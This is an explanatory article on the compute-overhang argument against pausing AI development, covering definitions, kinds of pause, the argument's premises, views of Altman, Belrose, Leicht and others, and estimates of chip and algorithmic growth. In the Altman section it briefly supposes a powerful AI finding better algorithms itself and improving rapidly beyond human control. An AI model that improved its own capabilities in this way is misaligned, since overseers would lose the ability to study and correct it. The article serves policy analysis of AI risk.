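# The compute-overhang argument against pausing AI development

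## What a compute overhang is and what an AI pause would stop

The compute-overhang argument against pausing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that computing power would keep accumulating during a pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous than steady progress would have been. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the calculations the chips perform. A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers could use to raise AI capabilities quickly once they were allowed to. A pause is a temporary halt to a specified part of AI development.

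Suppose governments ban, for four years, every training run larger than the largest so far. In a training run, many thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Before the ban, the leading company trained its best model on 100,000 chips in three months. During the ban, the company can still sell access to its models, so it keeps buying chips to serve its customers. When the ban ends, it owns 500,000 chips, each four times as fast as the old ones, and its next three-month run uses twenty times as much computation as the last. Without the ban, the company would probably have reached that scale gradually, slightly more than doubling the computation each year, and its engineers, customers and regulators would have had a model to study at each step instead of facing the whole increase at once.

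In 2026, several heads of AI companies asked for some kind of slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement of AI models so that risk prevention could keep up. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, while President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Employees of the leading laboratories also discussed the subject in an open letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with proposals for legislation.

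### Inputs and effective compute

What a model can do depends on compute, algorithms, data and engineers. Algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for training it. Data includes text, images, and automatically scored tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Engineers keep 100,000 chips working on one job, drawing on their memory of what broke in earlier runs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a very large training run goes better if the laboratory did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

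Researchers usually compare amounts of compute as ratios, because each step up in capability requires multiplying compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes. Buying 100,000 chips doubles the compute of a company that already has 100,000, but adds only 10% for a company with a million and has a much smaller effect on its next model.

Better methods can stand in for chips. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with less computation, and effective compute combines the two:

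effective compute = physical computation × gain from better algorithms

In the story above, physical computation grew by a factor of 20. Suppose researchers also kept improving their methods on models small enough to be legal, and by the end of the ban could reach any given test score with a fifth of the computation. The algorithmic gain is then 5, and effective compute has grown by a factor of 20 × 5 = 100. Matching the first model trained after the ban with the old methods would take 100 times the computation used before the ban.

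An older example from outside machine learning shows hardware and algorithmic gains multiplying. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, cites a 2010 finding by the US President's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark production-planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. This is only one planning problem, so the split is weak evidence about language models. The formula also simplifies by treating the gain from a new method as equal at every scale. AI Impacts notes that some algorithmic improvements only become worthwhile in larger runs, so researchers confined to small models might miss them.

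### Four meanings of "overhang"

People often mean different things by "compute overhang". The LessWrong post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when its author asked some friends to define the term, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author found this definition useless because the amount of hardware needed depends on the algorithms, and with arbitrarily good algorithms very little would be enough. It helps to distinguish four meanings.

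In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which, by the time somebody creates human-level software, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of it at great speed. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes how this might happen. Chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove extremely hard to find, so once somebody finds them, AIs could soon outnumber humans. The delay in Bostrom's scenario comes from the difficulty of the software, not from a law or ban. *Hardware overhang*, a short entry from AI Impacts, adds the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and the first powerful AIs remain rare.

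In the policy sense, a rule or a developer's own restraint causes the delay. AI Impacts defines the size of the overhang as how much leading laboratories could improve their models in a short time, mainly through bigger training runs, once they were both willing and allowed to. The natural unit is orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. The company in the story has a 20-fold overhang, or 1.3 orders of magnitude.

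"Overhang" can also refer to spare capacity for running copies of a finished model, which exists because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts post estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors and that the finished model can run on about eight. On those figures, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. The commenter adds that the gap grows with model size, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) puts the number of copies for a future human-level model in the millions. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a web page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone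 Dies*, makes the same point about hardware that becomes available when training ends.

The last meaning concerns unused algorithmic ideas. On LessWrong, "overhang" in this sense refers to a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones. One commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* described the possibility that researchers are one or a few easy insights away from building human-level AI with much less compute than the largest training runs already use. The evidence that algorithms could become so much more efficient is indirect. Yudkowsky and Soares's page compares a modern data centre, which draws as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who runs on about as much power as a large light bulb. The comparison suggests that much more efficient designs are physically possible, but it doesn't show how long people would need to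 find them.

A company can have a large compute overhang in the sense of spare capacity without having one in the policy sense, and vice versa. For example, a company under no restriction that has just used all 10,000 of its chips for one training run has spare capacity, because it can now run more than a thousand copies of the model. It has no overhang in the policy sense, because it was already training as large a model as its hardware permitted. If a cap instead limited the company to training on a twentieth of its chips, it would have a large overhang in the policy sense. But if the model it hoped to build needed nearly all of its chips to run, it would have almost no room for extra copies.

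The argument against pausing depends on the policy sense, since that is the overhang a pause would create. Mixing up the meanings makes the argument look stronger than it is. A training cluster can run a million copies of the model it trained, which is a serious worry, but this follows from how developers build these models and would be true without a pause. A pause can make the worry larger, because the extra chips that allow a bigger training run afterwards can also run more copies. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* has separate parameters for investment, hardware efficiency, software efficiency and the gap between training and running costs. In its short-timeline scenario, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly raise the maximum speed of progress later, since developers could run more AI researchers once such systems existed. The model is only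 illustrative, and this result depends on its parameters.

### Kinds of pause

What builds up during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. Five kinds of restriction go by the name:

- A full stop ends large training runs, research into more capable AI and the addition of new chips.
- A training-compute cap limits how much computation may go into training one model and leaves other work free.
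- A halt to all capability research ends large runs and the search for better methods, while chip factories and existing AI services carry on.
- A limit on chips restricts how much hardware developers can get and leaves them free to use what they have.
- A slower pace lets capabilities rise, at less than the speed developers would choose.

The example's figures show how much these restrictions differ. The largest run before the restriction has an effective compute of 1. Over four years, available computation grows twentyfold unless someone limits chips, and methods improve fivefold unless research stops. Under the slower pace, the largest permitted run grows by 50% each year.

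| Restriction for four years | Best model when it ends | Largest run then possible | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | none |
| Full stop | 1 | 1 | none |
| Training-compute cap | 5 | 100 | 20 times |
| Halt to all capability research | 1 | 20 | 20 times |
| Limit on chips | 5 | 5 | none |
| Slower pace | about 25 | 100 | about 4 times |

The cap and the research halt produce jumps of the same size, but the jump after the cap ends at a model with five times the effective compute, because researchers spent the four years improving their methods. The limit on chips produces no jump, because factories still have to make the chips that a larger run would need. For similar reasons, AI Impacts calls the blanket claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong", since it clearly fails for measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas. It considers a cap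 on training compute the most central example of a policy that might create one. The table assumes that companies keep ordering chips at the old rate while they are barred from using them for larger runs, which is questionable.

People often use "full pause" for a measure that leaves the chip factories running, which belongs in the table's row for the research halt. Some other measures hardly fit the table. If laboratories keep building models but delay releasing them, capabilities inside the laboratories grow as before, so ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing. Under a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), unused chips matter only if somebody evades or repeals the ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed such a ban.

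Most of the proposals company heads made in 2026 were for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for speed limits, including a waiting period before developers may use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself delayed one large training run by at least six weeks but let smaller-scale research continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland wanted something closer to the research halt, with AI research and development stopped as soon as possible and the time used to negotiate an international slowdown with China. An objection to one of these proposals may not apply to another.

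### First-order and second-order effects

The first-order, or direct, effect of a pause is that dangerous capabilities arrive later. For four years in the story, nobody who obeys the law trains a model with more than the old amount of computation.

Second-order effects come from how people and markets respond to a pause. One is the overhang itself, which exists because customers kept paying for AI services and the company kept buying chips to supply them. Another is that competitors catch up while the leader stays at the cap. Researchers barred from training larger models might also look for better methods, which would make the eventual jump larger, though AI Impacts doubts that laboratories can redirect their staff and money like this. Other effects would make the jump smaller. More capable models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and useful data, which all speed up further progress,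 and a pause weakens each of these.

"Second-order" refers to the number of causal steps, not the size of the effect. A response to a pause can outweigh the pause itself, and whether it does depends heavily on what happens in the months after the restriction ends. If the company in the story can immediately make full use of its twentyfold compute, it soon has the model it would have had without the ban. In that case, the ban has kept capabilities lower for four years, but the company has skipped the intermediate models. If the company can only resume growing at its old speed, every later model arrives four years late and there is no jump in capability.

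## The argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument that a pause would do harm has five premises and a conclusion:

1. During the pause, the computing power that developers could use for larger training runs keeps growing.
2. The pause ends, and it ends abruptly.
3. Developers then turn the accumulated computing power into more capable models quickly.
4. As a result, the world spends less time with models that are advanced but not yet dangerous.
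5. The time lost with those models is worth more for safety than the time gained by the delay.
6. Therefore the pause raises total risk.

The argument depends on premise 1 because delay alone creates no overhang. A commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a LessWrong post about plans for new chip factories, illustrated this with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years and then carries on where they left off. Powerful AI would arrive twenty years later, but its development would be no faster than before. A pause does more than delay AI only if something useful accumulates during it, as the company's chips did in the four-year ban described earlier.

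Premise 2 contains two claims, that the pause will end and that it will end abruptly. A permanent ban that nobody breaks produces no jump, and neither does a pause that governments lift in small steps. If the company with the twentyfold overhang could increase the size of its largest training run by only 50% a year after the ban ended, it would need more than seven years to reach the scale its chips allowed on the first day.

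The argument depends on premise 3 because a company may own enough chips for a run twenty times larger and still need a long time to make it work.

Premise 4 depends on the capability level at which models become dangerous. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, describes capability as a scale from 0 to 10. If models gain one point in each of ten periods, researchers get to work with models at 3, 6 and 9. If a pause holds models at 0 for nine periods and they gain all ten points in the last, researchers get almost no time with models in between. According to the post, somebody might reasonably prefer the steady climb, but this preference assumes that danger starts near 10. If it starts at 2, models are dangerous for most of the climb.

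Premise 5 compares the months a pause adds, when only today's models exist, with the months it takes away, when researchers and governments could have studied better ones. The post's author thinks opponents of pausing rely on a prior belief that people need enough well-managed time with increasingly powerful models to make superintelligence safe. The conclusion also depends on the pause having no other large effect on risk, such as letting rivals catch up or giving governments time to negotiate.

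### The weak conclusion and the strong one

Suppose that, without a pause, advanced models would arrive in month 24 and dangerous ones in month 48. If governments instead halt large training runs for 36 months, starting today, developers then use the chips they have accumulated to reach advanced models in month 40 and dangerous ones in month 52.

| | Without the pause | With the pause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
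| Months before advanced models | 24 | 40 | +16 |
| Months with advanced models before dangerous ones | 24 | 12 | −12 |
| Months until dangerous models | 48 | 52 | +4 |

The 36-month pause delays dangerous models by only four months and halves the time researchers have with the advanced ones. Premises 1 to 4 support only the weak conclusion that a pause helps less than it seems. If a month of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens, the pause still does some good, because it gains 16 months and loses 12.

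The months gained early, minus the months lost later, always equal the delay in the arrival of dangerous models. So if the pause doesn't make those models arrive sooner, it can hurt safety work overall only if later months are worth more than earlier ones. Premise 5 adds this claim, which leads to the strong conclusion, that the pause does harm. In the example, the pause does harm if a month with advanced models is worth more than 16/12, or about 1.3, months with today's models.

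The required ratio rises when developers catch up more slowly. If they reached advanced models in month 50 and dangerous ones in month 66, the pause would gain 26 early months and lose 8 later ones. A month with advanced models would then have to be worth more than 3.25 early months for the pause to do harm. Someone who doubts that developers would catch up quickly can therefore accept that later months are more valuable and still favour a pause.

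*Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly divides the strong conclusion into two claims. The first is that most progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, will come from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound after a pause will be so fast that safety research ends up further behind at the same level of capability. The paper sets the first claim aside and disputes the second, mainly by questioning premises 1 and 3. It also says people should presume that a second-order effect is smaller than the first-order one until somebody has examined the details.

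Several readers of that post defended the overhang argument, and one thought the disagreement depended on the kind of pause. This reader accepted the post's reasoning for a thorough halt to AI research, in which only hardware would improve much, but considered such a halt unrealistic. The reader guessed that if governments stopped only the largest training runs, about 90% of the overhang problem would remain, because existing language models are already valuable enough to sustain investment in chips and better methods.

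### Four objections that people run together

According to the same post, people who warn about overhangs often leave unclear which of four objections they are making:

- A pause would do net harm.
- A pause would help less than a simple estimate suggests.
- Trying to bring about a pause would create bad publicity.
- The effort would do more good elsewhere.

The strong conclusion is that a pause would do net harm, and the weak one is that it would help less than expected. The objections about publicity and effort apply only to the campaign for a pause, so a person could think the campaign a mistake and still welcome a pause that a legislature had already enacted.

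The weak conclusion lends some support to the objection about effort, because a policy that achieves less than its supporters expect compares worse with the alternatives. But the post's author finds that comparison hard to make without detailed models of the trade-offs in each proposal. The objection also doesn't show that a pause would do net harm, since campaigning for a pause may be a poor use of time even if the pause itself would make the world safer.

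### Sam Altman's case for an early start

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of the argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The transition from the first AGI to far more powerful successors is known as takeoff. Altman considered an early first AGI and a slow takeoff the safest combination, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff, since there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe.

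Altman was discussing when AGI should arrive, so he didn't need premise 2. He assumed that unused computing power would grow over time and that developers could exploit it quickly, but he didn't estimate how much it would grow or how quickly they could use it. He gave more support for premise 5, writing that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models and that releasing stronger systems step by step would let institutions adapt while the stakes were fairly low. But he didn't compare the value of that experience with the value of the time a delay would provide.

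In the same post, he expects that developers will need to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, and suggests that the most advanced projects may at some point have to limit how fast they increase the compute they use for new models. His case for an early start is therefore compatible with a pause close to AGI.

One reader in the *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* discussion couldn't see why an early AGI meant less overhang. The reader argued that if AGI arrived soon, developers would not yet have spent as much on compute as they could, so they could still expand it suddenly. Another reader took Altman to mean that, after a ten-year delay, hardware would be so much better that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader then proposed distinguishing two cases that people both describe as AGI in ten years. In one, researchers work steadily and need ten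 years. In the other, they pause for ten years and then build AGI almost at once.

Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the longer reasoning behind Altman's post in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably manage and study, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to control. The aim is to have as much time as possible between the two. If researchers have already found nearly the best algorithms, the first AI can improve only with more chips, and assembling those takes time and attracts attention. If researchers have held back from improving algorithms, the first AI could discover better ones itself and improve rapidly on existing chips. In this version, the AI, rather than its developers, does the rapid conversion described in premise 3.

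Alexander thought hurrying would be worthwhile only if it gained time later, if a little of that later time was worth a lot of time now, and if companies and governments then used it responsibly. He doubted all three. Alignment researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing models. The case for hurrying depends on the overhang because, as he also noted, the wish for gradual change alone supports a much slower policy than OpenAI's, in which a company releases a model, waits until society has adapted and researchers have learned what they can from it, and only then releases the next.

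Altman's later conduct drew a different criticism. Less than a year after his post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this would increase the overhang he claimed to worry about. Its author didn't expect him to raise the full sum, but calculated that 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy, the author added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

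A defender of the argument in the LessWrong discussion replied that the danger comes from idle chips. If every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, capabilities rise continuously and developers see problems as they appear. That is true while all chips are in use, but more factories would mean that more chips accumulate during any later pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares's web page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls Altman's use of the argument a hollow excuse. Altman's conduct bears on his sincerity, not on the premises, but Yudkowsky and Soares also attack the argument itself. They object to premise 5, denying that building AIs sooner teaches anyone how to make them care about what their designers want. They also suspect that intelligence has thresholds. Humans went from chimpanzee-level intelligence to their own in little evolutionary time, and other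 animals had no chance to adapt. If AI crosses a similar threshold, the period with advanced but safe models could be very short even without a pause, so the loss described in premise 4 would be small.

### Nora Belrose and the 2023 debate

The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose reached the strong conclusion in 2023, during an online debate about pausing. She argued mainly against the pause that governments were likely to enact, rather than the one its advocates would design. She expected the government version to cover only some countries and leave hardware development unrestricted.

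Belrose defends premise 1 by pointing out that most proposals of the time restricted training but not chip research, and she estimates how much cheaper computing would become. For premise 2, she argues that when to lift the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research, and that countries outside the pause would effectively set a deadline as they caught up. She thinks a carefully phased ending would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause.

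She mostly assumes premise 3. She says that better hardware would become available for training as soon as the pause ended, and infers a rapid rise in capabilities without examining what else a larger training run requires. For premise 4, she argues that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered, because each increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement. Premise 5 rests on her view that safety research needs feedback from advanced models. She adds that those who want a pause carry the burden of proof.

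Belrose would still oppose a pause if the overhang argument were refuted. She also predicts that a partial pause would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. A worldwide pause would avoid some of this, but she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

Alexander later summarised the debate and explained why hardly anyone in it defended a simple six-month halt. He expected every company to rush to exploit the accumulated improvements when the halt ended, so he concluded that it would be counterproductive. He supported premise 5 only briefly, arguing that gradual progress lets people find and correct faults in relatively simple systems first. He counted extra time for safety research as a real benefit, but thought that a six-month halt at an arbitrary date would waste much of it.

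Some participants accepted premise 5 but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if time with advanced models is the most valuable kind, developers should keep going for now and pause just before they would build the first dangerous model, so that researchers could spend the pause studying the best models that were still safe. But nobody may recognise the right moment. Another proposal was to keep the pause in place until a regulator could examine each new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). The regulator would then approve models one at a time, so the pause might never end abruptly in the way premise 2 describes.

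### Anton Leicht's case for keeping the overhang small

In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He was responding to growing demonstrations and to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction.

Leicht considers today's small overhang fortunate. In his account, researchers have made each technical breakthrough about as early as the available chips allowed, so a shortage of hardware slows every further jump. The slower pace leaves time to deal with risks as they appear. The shortage also means that only large organisations with conspicuous infrastructure can build the most capable models, which makes them easier to regulate. He also values the fact that several private companies share the lead and that liberal democracies control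 most of the supply chain. He wants to keep these conditions rather than "reshuffle the deck".

Leicht's claim that the overhang is small today describes what a pause might spoil, and isn't one of the numbered premises. He assumes that a pause would make the overhang larger and that developers would exploit it, and he mentions the safety value of gradual progress only in passing. The bill that prompted his essay also fits premise 1 poorly, because a halt to data-centre construction would limit the accumulation of computing power.

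Leicht's main argument for the strong conclusion is political. If only the United States paused, he argues, chips, money and talent would move to other countries, where American voters would have no influence over them. Preventing that would take an enforceable international treaty, which would be slow to negotiate. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic pause and leave the treaty for later. He considers a domestic pause without the treaty worse than no pause at all.

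He also makes the objections about publicity and effort. He predicts that moderate politicians will condemn the pause to prove they aren't hostile to technology, and that the safety movement will suffer from its association with the pause. He would rather advocates work first on transparency rules, then on independent audits of AI companies, and finally on narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits reveal. These objections don't depend on any of the premises about overhangs.

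A supporter of an international pause objected to the card-game comparison in a reply, "Contra Leicht on AI Pauses", arguing that people would use a pause to improve their situation rather than draw a new one at random. The critic also thought compute overhang was a minor matter, because progress will speed up far more once AI systems do AI research without human help. The critic therefore expected the period with advanced but safe models to be short with or without a pause. The critic added that Leicht's plan includes no response if audits show that only a worldwide halt would make AI safe enough.

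Leicht responded that a pause would change AI development as well as delay it. He expected AI companies to suffer heavy financial losses and some of their computing power to go to other uses. He also expected other groups to look for new ways to build advanced AI, perhaps ways designed to escape notice, since everyone now knows it is possible in principle. This defence weakens premise 1, because companies in financial trouble buy fewer chips, so less computing power accumulates during the pause. The harm Leicht describes would come from different developers starting again with different methods, and it could happen without any compute overhang.

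## How much unused capacity builds up during a pause

People who accept premise 1, that usable computing power keeps growing during a pause, disagree about how fast it would grow. Belrose's 2023 figure for chip improvement implies that a fixed training budget would buy about 2.3 times as much computation after a three-year pause. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* arrived at 32,000 times.

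The two were measuring different things. Estimates of an overhang draw on four quantities:

- Performance per dollar is how much computing power a dollar's worth of chips provides.
- The installed stock is the total computing power of the AI chips in use.
- Algorithmic progress is the saving in computation from better methods.
- Willingness to spend is how much developers and investors will pay for training runs and data centres.

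The installed stock of chips grows because companies spend more on them and because each dollar buys more performance. Multiplying that growth by growth in spending or in performance per dollar therefore counts the same increase twice.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined computing power of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This trend is based on only three years and one big change of chip generation, but the growth rate is the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip, sold since 2025, gives about 37 times as much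 performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also 49% a year. These figures use the manufacturers' stated peak speeds, which chips often don't reach in real use.

The installed stock has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it tripled in 2025, when total sales reached the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running at the end of the year, because chips take months to install. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. It also saw signs of further slowing but couldn't rule out chance.

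Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2.8 each year. Amodei guessed a factor of about four. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about three, but this comes from the falling price of running models, not of training them. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind obtained somewhat higher values in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale.

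*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a far higher estimate. It tracks the least training computation that any model has used to reach a given score, and combines the trends for different scores using subjective weights. The result shows how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Matching an existing capability may be much easier than setting a new record.

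How fast spending has grown depends on whose spending one counts. The cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of the hardware in leading AI supercomputers grows 1.9-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The largest cloud companies have increased their total capital spending by about 70% a year. Leading developers can increase spending faster than the industry for a while because they are taking a growing share of its chips.

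| Quantity | Growth per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times (1.36 to 1.66) | 3.3 times (2.5 to 4.6) |
| Installed stock | 2.5 to 3 times | 16 to 27 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.8 to 4 times | 22 to 64 times |
| Spending, large cloud companies | 1.7 times | 4.9 times |
| Spending, frontier training runs | 3.5 times | 43 times |

If cloud companies spend 1.7 times as much each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance, they buy 2.5 times as much computing power, which matches the growth in chip sales.

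### The sum for a three-year pause

Belrose expected performance per dollar to double every 2.5 years. At that rate, a developer's training run would be about 2.3 times as large after three years (2^(3/2.5)) if its budget and methods stayed the same.

The commenter assumed that all three factors would grow. For hardware, the commenter started from Nvidia's 4090 graphics card, which runs AI models about four times as fast as its predecessor, the 3090. Three more generations in three years, each four times better, would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. For algorithms, the commenter used 64 again, writing only that they had historically improved faster than hardware. Spending on the largest run would double each year, giving 8. Multiplying 64, 64 and 8 gives 32,768.

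The hardware figure is the weakest of the three. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, a 64-fold improvement in performance per dollar takes about ten years rather than three. The algorithms figure implies a fourfold gain each year, which is at the upper end of the usual estimates. The spending figure is modest compared with the actual growth in training costs.

| Growth over three years | Belrose | Commenter | Current figures |
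|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 2.3 | 64 | 3.3 |
| Spending | unchanged | 8 | 4.9 |
| Physical computation | 2.3 | 512 | 16 |
| Algorithmic progress | left out | 64 | 27 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 | 32,768 | about 440 |

The last column assumes that spending grows at the cloud companies' rate and that algorithms improve threefold a year. If spending on the largest run instead kept growing 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would rise about 3,800-fold. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of spending figure, though 3,800 is still far below the commenter's result.

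The commenter's hardware figure of 64 is the growth in what a fixed billion dollars would buy, so it leaves out any increase in spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and three more years at that rate would also multiply it by 64. The match doesn't confirm the commenter's figure, because OpenAI achieved most of its growth by tripling the electrical capacity of its data centres each year, which took a great deal of extra money. Using OpenAI's 64 for hardware and then multiplying by 8 for spending would count that money twice.

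Only part of the 440-fold difference between the last model before the pause and the first unrestricted one would be an overhang, because developers would probably have covered much of that distance in three years without a pause. As in the earlier four-year example, the jump after a training-compute cap or a halt to all capability research comes from the extra hardware alone, and here it is about 16-fold.

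### Whether companies would keep buying chips

A 16-fold jump requires chip purchases to grow during a pause as they would have without one. The main reply to premise 1 is that they wouldn't, since the chips exist only because companies expect to make money from AI. That expectation is also the reason they invest in new chip designs, factories and power plants. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* predicts that a pause would reduce investment in all of these, as well as in research and supporting infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. It says a sharp rise in capabilities after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back only one input while the rest grew as before.

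Past chip sales give this reply some support. The sixfold growth of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so buyers do respond to new capabilities. A ban on larger models would remove one of their reasons to expand.

Several commenters answered that training the largest models is only one use for chips. People would keep using existing models, and companies could still put them to new uses, for example in robotics. One commenter thought existing commitments would sustain investment in hardware research for a few years, and doubted that a pause would discourage people from entering the field unless it lasted five years or more and everyone expected it to continue.

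More recent figures support much of this answer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and systems that recommend videos or generate images. Demand for running models also pushed up chip rental prices by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another.

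Data centres already under construction would add more capacity. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Data centres begun before a three-year pause could therefore keep opening for most of its first two years, unless their owners cancelled them.

Use of existing models can grow without a proportional increase in chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, customers' use would have to grow very quickly for chip purchases to keep growing as they did before the pause.

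*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the 2023 chip shortage showed manufacturers were cautious even in a boom, and that they would cut back further if their biggest customers bought less. A commenter replied that factories take time to build and that Nvidia, as a near-monopolist, profits from producing less than buyers want. During a shortage, a fall in orders first shortens the queue of buyers, and reduces production only if it is large enough to clear that queue.

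The fall in AI shares in November 2026 shows how quickly investors can change their minds. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, an opinion article by MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), describes a market crash that wiped out about $3 trillion. President Trump blamed it on the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, and some commentators said that investors feared stricter regulation of AI. MacCarthy and Klaus think investors had mainly concluded that AI would earn too little. The research firm Gartner had estimated in October that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure by 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 17% the following week, though they later recovered somewhat.

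Both explanations support the first step of the demand reply. If investors sold because they feared regulation, then the prospect of restrictions is enough to make data centres harder to finance. If they sold because they expected low revenue, then investment does follow expected sales, as the reply assumes. Neither explanation shows how far chip purchases would fall, and share prices can drop long before shipments do. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, just before the crash.

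Local opposition could slow construction more directly. MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that support a pause on data-centre construction. They expect developers to respond by training fewer large models and using more of their chips to serve customers. A training-compute cap would push companies the same way but, unlike the votes, would not by itself restrict the supply of hardware.

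To estimate how much the demand reply could change the overhang, suppose that purchases in the year before the pause made up two thirds of the installed stock, as they did in 2025, when the stock tripled. Suppose also that performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year and that old chips stay in use.

| Yearly spending on chips during the pause | Installed stock after three years |
|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 18 times |
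| Stays at the level of the year before | 5.7 times |
| Falls by half at once and stays there | 3.3 times |
| Falls by 90% at once and stays there | 1.5 times |

Even if spending stopped growing, the stock would multiply by more than five. If investment in chip design also collapsed and chips stopped improving, the stock would triple with level spending and double if spending halved. Lower demand for chips can therefore remove most of the overhang, but not all of it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a cap on the largest training runs would probably slow the growth in chip purchases but not stop them. A long halt that investors expected to continue would produce results closer to those at the bottom of the table.

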